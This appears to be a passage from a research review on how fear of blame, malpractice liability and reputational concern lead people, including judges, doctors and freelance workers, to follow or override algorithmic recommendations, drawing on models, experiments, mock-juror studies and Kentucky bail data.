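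All of this assumes that withholding the score is neutral. If the audit trail records the hidden score and an investigator could look it up after a bad outcome, the judge may try to guess it and protect herself anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess recognise part of this problem, noting that withholding the score could itself suggest an especially high or low risk.

Some experimental evidence supports withholding, though not its effect on blame. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,083 online participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76 per cent of decisions right.

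Participants without advice got 69.5 per cent right, and those with ordinary recommendations got 76.2 per cent. When the algorithm gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types, the figure rose to 78.8 per cent. The best result, 81.6 per cent, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation. Its designers had ignored engineering applicants, all of whom participants already knew to be good, and fitted its advice to the sales and communications applicants. Combining this approach with withholding recommendations produced 80.1 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best result.

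Participants could earn a $2 bonus for a correct decision and faced no extra penalty for a failed override. Withholding must therefore have helped them in some other way, perhaps by making them use what they knew about the role. It is still unknown whether it would also reassure a judge who feared blame.

### One-sided visibility

McLaughlin and Spiess allow for penalties for both risky and safe choices that turn out wrong, but expect the penalty for risky ones to be much larger in many institutions. One reason is that mistaken releases come to light and needless detentions don't. A manager who rejects a good applicant is similarly safe from blame, because the applicant never gets the chance to perform well. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit. We should therefore expect people to be much more afraid to override a recommendation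 to play safe than a recommendation to take a risk.

One-sided visibility also makes it harder to learn from experience. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes a model of judges who lose trust in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes. The model can't be applied to pretrial detention, because detaining a defendant hides what he would have done if released. A judge who always follows recommendations to jail will never see a false alarm, so nothing she observes will reduce her trust in them.

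In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, a model of expert advice without an algorithm, Lukyanov and Vlasova show the general logic of playing safe. Only risky advice can raise or lower an expert's reputation, so she recommends the risky option only if its chance of success is at least

loss from failure / (gain from success + loss from failure).

If a failure damages an expert's reputation three times as much as a success improves it, she needs a 75 per cent chance of success to recommend a risk, however much the client stands to gain. This figure depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain, so caring more about reputation, which scales both equally, doesn't change it. If failures become relatively more damaging as an expert's standing rises, senior experts will recommend risks less often than junior ones but be right more often when they do. Lukyanov and Vlasova also give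 a counterexample in which successes become more valuable as standing rises and senior experts take more risks.

An algorithm's recommendation could shift some of the blame for a failure away from the expert, reducing her loss from failure relative to her gain from success. Suppose the algorithm recommends the risky option, and a failure now harms her reputation only as much as a success improves it. The chance of success she needs to choose that option then falls from 75 to 50 per cent. In Albright's model, a lenient recommendation can similarly reduce the penalty a judge faces for a bad outcome.

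Protection from blame can improve decisions. Suppose society considers a failed release and a needless detention equally bad, but publicity makes a failed release twice as bad for the judge. She will release only defendants whose risk of failure is at most one in three. If a recommendation to release removes the extra blame, she will release defendants with a risk of up to one in two, as society would want. McLaughlin and Spiess accept as an exception that when the decision-maker already weighs errors differently from the designer, her reluctance to deviate from the recommendation may bring her choices closer to what the designer wants.

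### Two liability rules for doctors

For doctors, much of the penalty comes from malpractice law. In *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, Dai and Singh model a doctor who chooses between a standard treatment plan and a nonstandard one, such as a higher dose of a chemotherapy drug. She can first consult an AI system that recommends one of the two. Dai and Singh compare a rule that uses the AI's recommendation to enforce the current standard of care with one that makes the recommendation itself the standard.

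| What the doctor does | If the AI enforces the current standard | If the AI sets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Follows advice to use the standard plan | Protected | Protected |
| Follows advice to use the nonstandard plan | Liable for harm | Protected |
| Overrides advice to use the standard plan | Liable for harm | Liable for harm |
| Overrides advice to use the nonstandard plan | Protected | Liable for harm |

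Dai and Singh treat the first rule as current legal practice. Under it, the standard plan protects the doctor whatever the AI recommends, so she has a legal reason to override a nonstandard recommendation. If she chooses the nonstandard plan, the AI's advice still matters as evidence, making a lawsuit less likely if she followed it and more likely if she went against it. The second rule protects her whenever she follows the AI and exposes her to liability whenever she overrides it.

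In the model, the doctor decides whether to consult the AI and, separately, whether to follow it. Consulting it earns her a fee but has a downside for the patient, such as a loss of privacy. For the patient's sake, the doctor should consult it only when she is unsure enough that its answer could change the treatment.

Suppose she is almost certain that the nonstandard plan is right and will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. Consulting the AI earns her the fee, and it will probably recommend the same plan. If she is a little less certain, the AI is more likely to recommend against the plan, and the patient is more likely to come to harm. If both happen, she will have ignored a warning that a court can see, so she prefers not to consult the AI. She consults it again only when she is unsure enough that its recommendation could change her mind.

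Let *s* be the chance that the standard plan is right, ρ the chance that the AI is right, and *L* the amount by which its advice raises or lowers her expected liability. Harm occurs under the nonstandard plan only if the standard plan was right. In that case, the AI contradicted her with probability ρ and supported her with probability 1 − ρ. Consulting the AI and ignoring it therefore adds *s*(2ρ − 1)*L* to her expected liability.

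In one numerical example under the first rule, the right plan is worth 100 more to the patient than the wrong one, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Consulting it costs the patient 5 and earns the doctor 6. The nonstandard plan earns her an extra 40, but if it harms the patient, her expected liability is 20, which the AI's advice raises or lowers by 10. She gives equal weight to her own money and the patient's welfare.

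| Chance that the standard plan is right | Best for the patient | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Don't consult | Consults, but always prescribes the nonstandard plan |
| 17–25% | Don't consult | Doesn't consult |
| 25–29% | Consult and follow | Doesn't consult, and prescribes the nonstandard plan |
| 29–75% | Consult and follow | Consults and follows |
| 75–89% | Don't consult | Consults and follows |
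| Above 89% | Don't consult | Consults, but always prescribes the standard plan |

According to Dai's summary of the research, reported in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), doctors overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them, instead of using it when they are uncertain. The doctor in the example both overuses and avoids the AI, but she still consults it when she is most uncertain. Her avoidance harms patients only in the range from 25 to 29 per cent.

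Liability doesn't explain all of the overuse either, because without the fee, the doctor in the example would never consult an AI that she meant to ignore. But she would also avoid it more often when it could help, until the chance that the standard plan was right exceeded 35 per cent. Dai and Singh find that an insurer would do best to pay the fee only when the doctor follows the AI. This reduces pointless consultations but gives her another reason to follow it.

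A more accurate AI can make the doctor consult it less. If its accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the first band in the table shrinks from 17 to 12.5 per cent, because ignoring the AI becomes more likely to get her into trouble. Patients for whom she stops consulting it lose nothing, since she would have ignored its recommendation anyway.

If the AI's recommendation is the standard of care, a doctor no longer has to avoid the AI for fear that it will recommend a nonstandard plan and leave her exposed to liability if she follows it. But she may consult it for protection when the right treatment is already clear. If the liability for ignoring it is heavy, a doctor who prefers the nonstandard plan may also avoid consulting it in more cases. Dai and Singh conclude that neither rule is always better. They take the AI as given, but Luan, Singh and Dai, in *AI Bias Liability*, point out that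 rules about how practitioners use AI also affect how firms build it.

Protection could be even stronger if the manufacturer shared the liability for the AI's mistakes. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that a doctor might then minimise her liability by agreeing with an opaque system that is right less than half the time. Suppose she has no other information in a yes-or-no case, and sharing halves her liability when she agrees with a wrong answer. If the system is right 40 per cent of the time, her expected liability is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the full amount if she agrees and 0.40 if she disagrees. She therefore agrees, although she would be right more often if she always disagreed.

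How much protection doctors get in practice depends on courts and juries. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* reports that study participants favoured doctors who followed AI advice, even when the advice was wrong.

### Blame protection or habit?

People might also follow recommendations because they are used to accepting defaults. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) mentions some people who follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility and others who "rubber stamp" it because they lack the time, context or skills to decide properly.

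Fear of blame can be hard to tell apart from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the penalty in their model could come from loss aversion. A loss-averse judge might compare every result with what the recommendation would have produced and feel losses twice as strongly as gains. If both errors are equally bad, she releases defendants against the recommendation only when their risk is at most one in three. The judge who feared an extra penalty as large as the harm from the error had the same limit, but the loss-averse judge would behave this way even if nobody were watching.

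An experimenter could separate fear of blame from a habit of accepting defaults by giving two groups the same cases, predictions and recommendations, but telling only one group that an evaluator will see which failures followed an override. If fear of blame causes the deference, that group should defer more, whereas a habit of accepting defaults should affect both groups equally. Varying who bears the loss from a failed override would also test for blame protection. More time per case should help people who accept recommendations unchecked because they are rushed, but do little for those who fear a lawsuit.

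One-sided visibility predicts that people will defer more to safe recommendations than to risky ones, but so does loss aversion if releasing the wrong person is the worse mistake. Finding this pattern is therefore not enough to show that one-sided visibility causes it.

Cases in which the decision-maker is certain reveal more about the kind of penalty she faces. If she fears only failed overrides, she will override advice that she knows is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed penalty for every override, successful or not, and find that people may then follow advice even when they are certain it is wrong. This penalty might come from a form she has to fill in, the discomfort of breaking a habit, or a manager who dislikes any deviation. Only the last involves blame, so an experimenter would still need to vary what the manager can see to tell whether blame is the reason she follows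 the advice.

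## Experiments on visible reliance and on blame

In July 2025, Almog tested whether freelancers would rely less on an AI when an evaluator could see their reliance. Almog used the employer name BuildingAI on Upwork, an online marketplace for short remote jobs, to hire 450 US workers with experience in data annotation or similar work. One worker later withdrew.

Each worker labelled 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. After each choice, the worker saw an AI's answer. If the two differed, she could keep her own or switch to the AI's, but not pick a third. The instructions correctly said that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time, and warned that it might do well on images that people find hard and miss some that look easy.

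The job paid $10. Workers knew that the firm would invite 30 per cent of them back for a second job at double the pay, guided by scores from a human-resources (HR) specialist. A third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them read that the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same kind of AI help. The stated criterion therefore gave workers no reason to care about anything except accuracy.

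| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer (all images) | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer (when the two differed) | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer right | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The difference in first answers could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are too large for that. The effect lasted through all 50 images, and Almog found no sign that it depended on gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds, or a tenth, longer than the others on each first answer but were no more accurate.

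The workers with visible reliance didn't become more selective, though they could have protected their accuracy by rejecting only the AI's worst suggestions. They were right as often as the workers with hidden reliance when they switched to the AI's answer, but less often when they kept their own. Almog also simulated removing 14 per cent of the hidden-reliance group's switches at random. This reduced that group's average gain from the AI from 23.8 points to 20.4, close to the 20.3 points gained by the workers with visible reliance.

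This doesn't fit the threshold rule very well. Under that rule, a small penalty changes only close calls, so each avoided switch should reduce accuracy only slightly. Here, workers made 4.3 fewer switches per hundred images and gained 3.5 fewer right answers from the AI, a loss of about 0.8 of a right answer per avoided switch. (The figure is 0.6 if we compare final accuracy without adjusting for the small difference in first answers.) If the workers had known how good their own answers were, only a λ above 0.6 could explain such a loss. More likely, they overrated the answers they kept, and a modest worry about their image was enough to make them keep many bad ones.

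### Did avoiding the AI make workers look better?

Almog later put 93 returning workers in the specialist's position, all of whom had done the first job with visible reliance. Each scored 20 real profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100, seeing only their accuracy and reliance in the first job. Each was more likely to be matched with a worker she had ranked highly, and earned $0.25 for every right answer that worker gave in the second job.

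An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by about one point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore hurt a profile slightly more than one more wrong answer. The effect of reliance was detectable individually for 70 of the 93 evaluators, and it was negative for 69 of those 70. The evaluators penalised others for using the AI even though they had worked under the same scrutiny themselves.

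The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from people like themselves. But with these weights, avoiding the AI would still have lowered their average score by about 1.2 points, because their lower reliance added about 1.5 points (4.3 × 0.36) and their lower accuracy subtracted 2.7. Avoiding a switch would have improved a worker's score only if it reduced their expected number of right answers by less than 0.36. The specialist may have weighed reliance differently, and Almog doesn't report an analysis of the specialist's scores.

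It is harder to say whether the evaluators were mistaken to penalise reliance. They would have been right if, among workers who were equally accurate in the first job, those who switched less did better in the second. Almog doesn't report that comparison, and there are reasons to expect either result.

Heavy reliance can be a sign of weak unaided skill, because someone whose first answers are usually right agrees with the AI more often and so has fewer chances to switch. But the second job offered AI help too, and accepting it was usually a good idea. A worker who always switched would expect to get 85 per cent right in that job, however poor her own guesses were. If she got only 80 per cent right in the first job, that was probably bad luck, since chance alone typically moves a score over 50 images by about five points. Her high reliance should then have raised an evaluator's forecast. The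 profiles gave switches as a share of all images, not of disagreements, so evaluators couldn't tell poor guessing from good use of advice.

The second job could provide a rough answer, because 135 workers accepted the invitation to return and the job included ten more images. Ten images measure one person's accuracy poorly, but across the whole group an effect as large as 0.36 would probably be visible if reliance varied by about ten points between workers.

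### What the workers were afraid of

At the end of the first job, Almog let workers choose whether a sentence in their public Upwork feedback would say that they worked hard, were skilled at such tasks, or had confidence in their own judgement. Among workers with hidden reliance, 57.3 per cent chose effort, 30.8 per cent skill and 11.9 per cent confidence. Workers with visible reliance learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Of these workers, 25.8 per cent chose confidence, although effort was still the most popular choice at 48.7 per cent.

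The instructions probably account for some of this shift, because they reminded workers in the visible group that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the sentence could help with this. But they didn't tell workers which sentence would help most, so the move towards confidence is still informative. A later questionnaire of 283 workers gave a similar result. In general, the workers rated effort as the most important quality to show an employer and confidence as the least important, but they reversed this order for work done with AI.

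To reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible, Almog told them the specialist already knew that all candidates had passed a careful screening and had a strong record on Upwork. Almog expected this to reduce the effect of visibility, but reliance fell by 4.6 points with the reassurance and 4.0 without it, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points with it and 2.8 without. Workers often said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

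Almog concludes that image concerns persist even when workers are confident that the evaluator recognises their quality. The test is weak, because the message praised every candidate equally. The candidates were still competing for a limited number of places, and the specialist had learned nothing about which of them was better. In Weitzner's model, workers signal because of this kind of uncertainty about who is skilled.

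Weitzner's main case assumes that high-skill workers are more accurate than the algorithm, but no worker in the experiment was more accurate than the AI when working without it. The experiment is closer to the case in which the algorithm beats everyone but workers still override it because observers take overriding as a sign of confidence. It isn't a direct test of that case either, because Weitzner's manager can see whether each override was right, while Almog's specialist saw only totals and so couldn't reward a worker for a successful override.

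Workers could still beat the AI on particular images, and some workers using the AI did better than the AI alone. Almog reports that 24.7 per cent of workers whose reliance was hidden finished above 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 18.5 per cent of those whose reliance was visible. Some of these successes must be due to luck, since a worker who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would finish above 85 per cent about half the time. On average, both groups would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

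### The same effect without career stakes

The Upwork result has another possible explanation. If an employer announces that an evaluator will see a number, workers may reasonably infer that the number matters, whatever the official criterion is. Almog's earlier experiment with 220 US participants from the research platform Prolific makes it less likely that this inference fully explains the result.

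Participants did the same kind of image task for $7, plus $5 if their final answer for one randomly chosen image was right. Afterwards, everyone joined a one- to two-minute video call to find out whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that the researcher on the call would also go over their AI use and compare it with the average. They would probably never meet the researcher again, and their AI use had no effect on their pay.

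They still switched less often, on 39.5 per cent of images instead of 44.0, and their accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.2 per cent. Almog estimates that they replaced AI answers that were right 85 per cent of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25 per cent of the time. The 85 per cent includes images on which the participant agreed with the AI, and the AI was probably right less often when they disagreed. If so, the participants' own answers must have been right less than 25 per cent of the time to produce the same loss of accuracy.

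Before the call, 42 of the 110 participants who expected a review of their AI use said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 others. The participants' overrides were strategic, but career concerns can't have been the reason. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points in both experiments, so embarrassment could account for much of the effect on Upwork. Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much, because the experiments differed in participants, pay and normal levels of reliance.

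In the Prolific experiment, the effect seemed to come almost entirely from non-white participants, whose reliance fell by 9.6 points more than that of white participants. Almog treated this analysis as exploratory. The Upwork experiment had twice as many people and showed no such difference, so the difference in the Prolific experiment may have been due to chance.

### How observers rate people who use AI

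In experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), described in PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, people who imagined using AI at work expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace than if they had used another tool. They also said they would be less willing to tell anyone they had used it.

The researchers then asked 1,215 people to rate hypothetical employees who had received help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than both other groups. The comparison with a colleague's help shows that observers weren't just marking people down for needing help. The penalty can also harm a person's chances of being hired, according to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

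Doctors seem to judge one another in a similar way. Almog cites *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, by Haiyang Yang and colleagues (2025), in which physicians read about hypothetical colleagues. The physicians rated those who relied on generative AI less favourably and thought their clinical skills were weaker.

An observer who knows only that someone used AI could reasonably suspect that the work took less effort, but a penalty is harder to justify when the observer can see the work. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports an experiment with 961 US office workers, who were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. Atlassian sells workplace software, so its result needs independent support.

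David Restrepo Amariles of the business school HEC Paris led a study of 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm. HRreview's *Shadow adoption of AI ‘creates accountability challenges’ in consulting firms* reports that the managers preferred content produced with AI, but often undervalued the effort behind it once they knew the analyst had used AI. Analysts who hid their AI use tended to get better evaluations. An employee in such a firm does best by using AI and hiding it, which isn't possible when the system records every recommendation and final choice.

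Most of these studies concern generative AI that helps produce work, where effort is a natural thing to ask about, whereas following a risk score doesn't save a judge much writing. Almog's peer ratings are closer to the problem of recommendations. They are also stronger evidence of a penalty, because the evaluators knew each worker's accuracy and could lose money by ranking workers badly.

Doctors also care what patients think. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care*, an experimental study from 2021, raised the concern that people might avoid medical AI because liability for its mistakes was unsettled. It noted that there were no precise rules for doctors who follow a recommendation or for those who override it. Experiments with mock jurors have since tested how people assign blame in the two cases.

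### Mock jurors and the choice of treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave a US sample one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital routinely used recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Each participant read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

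Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples of US adults, German adults and German doctors. German courts usually rely on medical experts they appoint, so doctors' opinions carry more weight there than those of lay jurors. The table gives the average ratings.

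| Sample | Followed standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Followed nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356 people) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, repeat (1,202) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors (248) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The article prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.)

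A doctor in this story who rejects standard advice both overrides the AI and gives the patient a larger, nonstandard dose, so the 1.90-point gap between following and rejecting standard advice in 2020 combines blame for both. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. Among those who gave the standard dose, doctors who had followed the AI scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who had overridden it (5.77 against 4.55). The difference was also 1.22 among those who gave the larger dose (5.09 against 3.87). Among doctors who responded to the AI in the same way, those who gave the standard dose scored 0.68 points higher than those who gave the larger one.

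In 2020, then, agreeing with the AI protected a doctor more than giving standard treatment did. This matches neither of the liability rules Dai and Singh modelled. Doctors were not fully protected when they overrode the AI to give standard treatment, or when they followed it and gave the nonstandard dose.

The protection was much smaller in the repeat. Among US adults, agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points and standard treatment added 0.29. Agreement added about 0.5 points among the German doctors and 0.2 among the German adults, who gave slightly more weight to standard treatment. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern reappeared among US adults despite rapid changes in attitudes to AI. But the gap between following and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Changed attitudes may explain this, as may the new wording, which asked participants to imagine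 themselves as jurors in a lawsuit.

Tacconelli and colleagues also describe following and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent. They count any difference smaller than half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points in the US sample, as equivalent. But the 0.71-point gap for standard advice, which they treat as important, is smaller than that. It is safer to conclude that any penalty for rejecting nonstandard advice is probably modest.

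Many participants failed the attention or comprehension checks in both studies. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 people for this reason. The groups they analysed ranged from 284 to 401 people, so they probably excluded more people from some versions of the story than from others. This could have made the groups less comparable, although the 2020 results held when the researchers included everyone.

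According to Relias Media, Stremitzer, who worked on both studies, concluded from the 2021 results that doctors should accept a standard recommendation unless they strongly suspect it is wrong, and should also accept a nonstandard one when in doubt. A doctor who followed this advice for legal reasons would be deferring strategically. Stremitzer adds that a doctor who strongly believes the AI is wrong should still override it, because this could prevent the harm altogether. The ratings don't measure that benefit, since the patient was harmed in every version.

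### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked for something closer to a verdict. Their participants, 1,334 US adults, read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology AI, give these results for the brain bleed:

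| What the mock jurors read | Share who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | about 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, and they learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

Overriding a correct alarm was clearly worse for the radiologist than missing the bleed together with the AI. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern, at 78.7 per cent against 63.5. The drop from 56 per cent with no AI to 50 per cent when the AI also missed the bleed could easily be chance, because each group had at most about 270 people. An AI that makes the same mistake as the radiologist may therefore protect her no better than having no AI.

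Once a hospital has the AI, though, the radiologist has to agree or disagree with it. In the brain-bleed case, a radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI was about 1.5 times as likely to be found liable as one who made the same mistake as the AI. The doctor in the earlier example of blame protection faced the same ratio, so she needed to be about 87 per cent confident to override, instead of 80 per cent.

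Bernstein told Brown University that telling mock jurors the error rates "made them more radiologist friendly". It reduced liability in both situations, but a radiologist who wrongly overrode the AI was still about 1.5 times as likely to be judged liable as one who made the same mistake as the AI (48.8 per cent against about 33). A radiologist who expected jurors to learn the error rates would have less to fear overall but almost as much reason, in relative terms, to follow the AI.

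It is also unclear whether the jurors used the error rate well. If half of an AI's alarms are false, a flagged patient still has a 50 per cent chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look at the scan again. Jurors may simply have concluded that the AI was unreliable, so ignoring it was excusable.

Hindsight makes a missed finding especially hard to defend. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, lay jurors can see it too and find it hard to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI alarm makes the miss even harder to defend, because the AI had flagged the abnormality before the patient came to harm.

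*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants that varied how the radiologist had worked. The AI flagged a brain bleed, and the radiologist wrongly decided there wasn't one. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of participants blamed a radiologist who had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent who blamed one who had looked twice.

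Both radiologists overrode the same correct alarm, so the jurors can't have been reacting only to the override. They seem to have wanted evidence that the radiologist had taken the case seriously. A second look takes time, which reduces one of the main benefits of AI. It might also protect radiologists without improving their diagnoses, if they came to treat it as a formality. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second look reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality, so its effect on whether radiologists follow or override the AI is uncertain.

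Participants in these studies didn't hear competing experts, argue with other jurors or decide how much a patient should receive. Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although expectations about a jury's verdict affect the settlement. The studies also measured only how observers assign blame, not how doctors make decisions. They show that following an AI can protect a doctor from blame, but not how many doctors follow one for that reason. The evidence for reputational overriding is more complete in this respect, because Almog measured the behaviour of the people being observed as well as their peers' opinions.

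### Competence and fault

The two groups of experiments seem to disagree, because observers think less of people who rely on AI but also blame people who reject its advice. Doctors have made both judgements, so the disagreement can't be simply between professionals and the public. The physicians in Haiyang Yang and colleagues' study thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker skills. In Tacconelli and colleagues' study, German doctors thought it more reasonable to follow an AI's advice than to reject it.

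The observers were answering different questions. An employer or colleague wants to know how able someone is, and often thinks about her work as a whole, so her reliance on AI suggests that the AI deserves some of the credit. A juror has to decide whether one choice was careless, and knows that it ended badly, so rejected advice looks like a warning that the doctor ignored. The studies also made different comparisons. Reif, Larrick and Soll compared people who used AI with people who didn't, whereas every doctor in the chemotherapy story had consulted the AI and could only accept or reject its advice.

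The law reinforces this difference. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) explains that English law holds doctors liable for choices that are unreasonable, not merely wrong. If a doctor departs from an established protocol without explaining why, a court may infer that she was negligent. Berz argues that an AI's better average accuracy shouldn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. Whether a doctor is as skilled as her colleagues think hardly matters, so long as she meets the standard of an ordinary competent doctor.

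The same person can face both pressures. Suppose the doctor who needed 87 per cent confidence to override the AI also cares about looking competent, and expects each visible switch to the AI's answer to be a tenth as bad for her as an error. Her threshold falls to 80 per cent, which is what accuracy requires, because the two distortions happen to cancel out. If only one failed override in five leads to a complaint, so the expected extra blame is a fifth as large, her threshold falls further, to about 73 per cent, and she overrides too often.

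On this account, people will override too much when observers see every day how much they rely on the algorithm but rarely trace a bad outcome to a particular choice, as in image labelling, and defer too much when a single failure can end in a lawsuit. The experiments fit this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to test it. A better test would show the same observers the same override twice, before and after they learn how it turned out, and include overrides that proved right. If the account is correct, observers should tend to rate a doctor as more able when they see her override the AI, and then blame her more than a doctor who followed it if the patient is harmed.

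## What court records show about judges and risk scores

Unlike the mock-juror studies, court records contain the decisions of working judges, many of whom face voters. But nobody controlled what those judges knew or who was watching them, so other explanations for their decisions are harder to rule out than in an experiment.

The Kentucky law of June 2011 comes closest to an experiment, because it added a recommendation to a risk level that judges could already see. After police booked a defendant into jail, a pretrial services officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant had another case pending (7 points) or a prior felony conviction (1 point). Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours, the officer described the defendant and the alleged incident to a judge, usually by phone. The officer could mention the risk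 level but not the points, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. McKay describes the case of Keith White, who couldn't pay the $7,500 bail his judge set and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The law required the call to include the risk level and recommended no money bail unless the risk was high. Judges who overrode the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

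The legislature was asking judges for a large change. According to Albright, 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. The recommendation covered scores up to 13, but a cutoff of 3 would have matched what judges were already doing.

### Two predictions

Albright's model assumes that a judge's only costs are to her reputation. If she doesn't require money and the defendant then misses court or is rearrested, everyone can see her mistake. If she does require money, nobody blames her for what he does after paying it, but she bears some cost if he can't pay and stays in jail. She therefore sets money bail when

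*m* × *C*ₘ > *d* × *C*_d,

where *m* is the chance of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) without money bail, *C*ₘ is what that misconduct costs the judge, *d* is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *C*_d is what his detention costs her.

Suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and a visible mistake is five times as bad for the judge as a detention. She sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. If a recommendation to be lenient halves the damage from a visible mistake, her limit rises to 20 per cent. She now releases defendants whose risk is between 10 and 20 per cent without money bail, although she has learned nothing new about them.

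Judges could already see the risk levels, so the law should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. If recommendations make visible mistakes less damaging to judges' reputations, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not with high-risk ones.

The first prediction is slightly too strong. The levels ranked defendants but didn't give probabilities, so a judge might not have known whether "moderate" meant a 10 or a 40 per cent risk. If the legislature recommended leniency for moderate-risk defendants, she could reasonably infer that they were safer than she had thought. She could therefore learn something from the recommendation even though she already knew the level.

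### What happened in Kentucky

Albright tested the predictions on about 131,000 bail decisions (the main regression lists 142,466) made between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the scoring method stayed the same. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences because a change in which defendants came before judges could be mistaken for a change in how judges decided.

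The first design uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group, since the law recommended nothing for them. After the law took effect, release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points more for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. The starting rate was 31 per cent, so this was an increase of about half. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Release rates for the two groups had not been diverging beforehand, although there were fewer than three months of earlier data to check.

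The second design covers only defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points received the recommendation and one with 14 didn't, though their risks were almost the same. The risk label also changes at this boundary, and about 60 per cent of defendants just above it had a felony conviction, compared with 40 per cent just below. Both differences also existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in leniency before the law from the gap after it.

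| Boundary | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (recommendation stops here after the law) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

An increase of 6.2 points is about 40 per cent of the rate for defendants with 14 points, which was 16 per cent.

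Some judges may have ignored the risk levels until the law made them compulsory, so part of the 6.2 points could come from judges seeing the words "high risk" for the first time rather than from the recommendation. The second row of the table shows a boundary where only the label should matter. The gap there before the law was 80 per cent as large as the gap afterwards. Albright infers that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the effect of the recommendation itself at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for these marginal cases.

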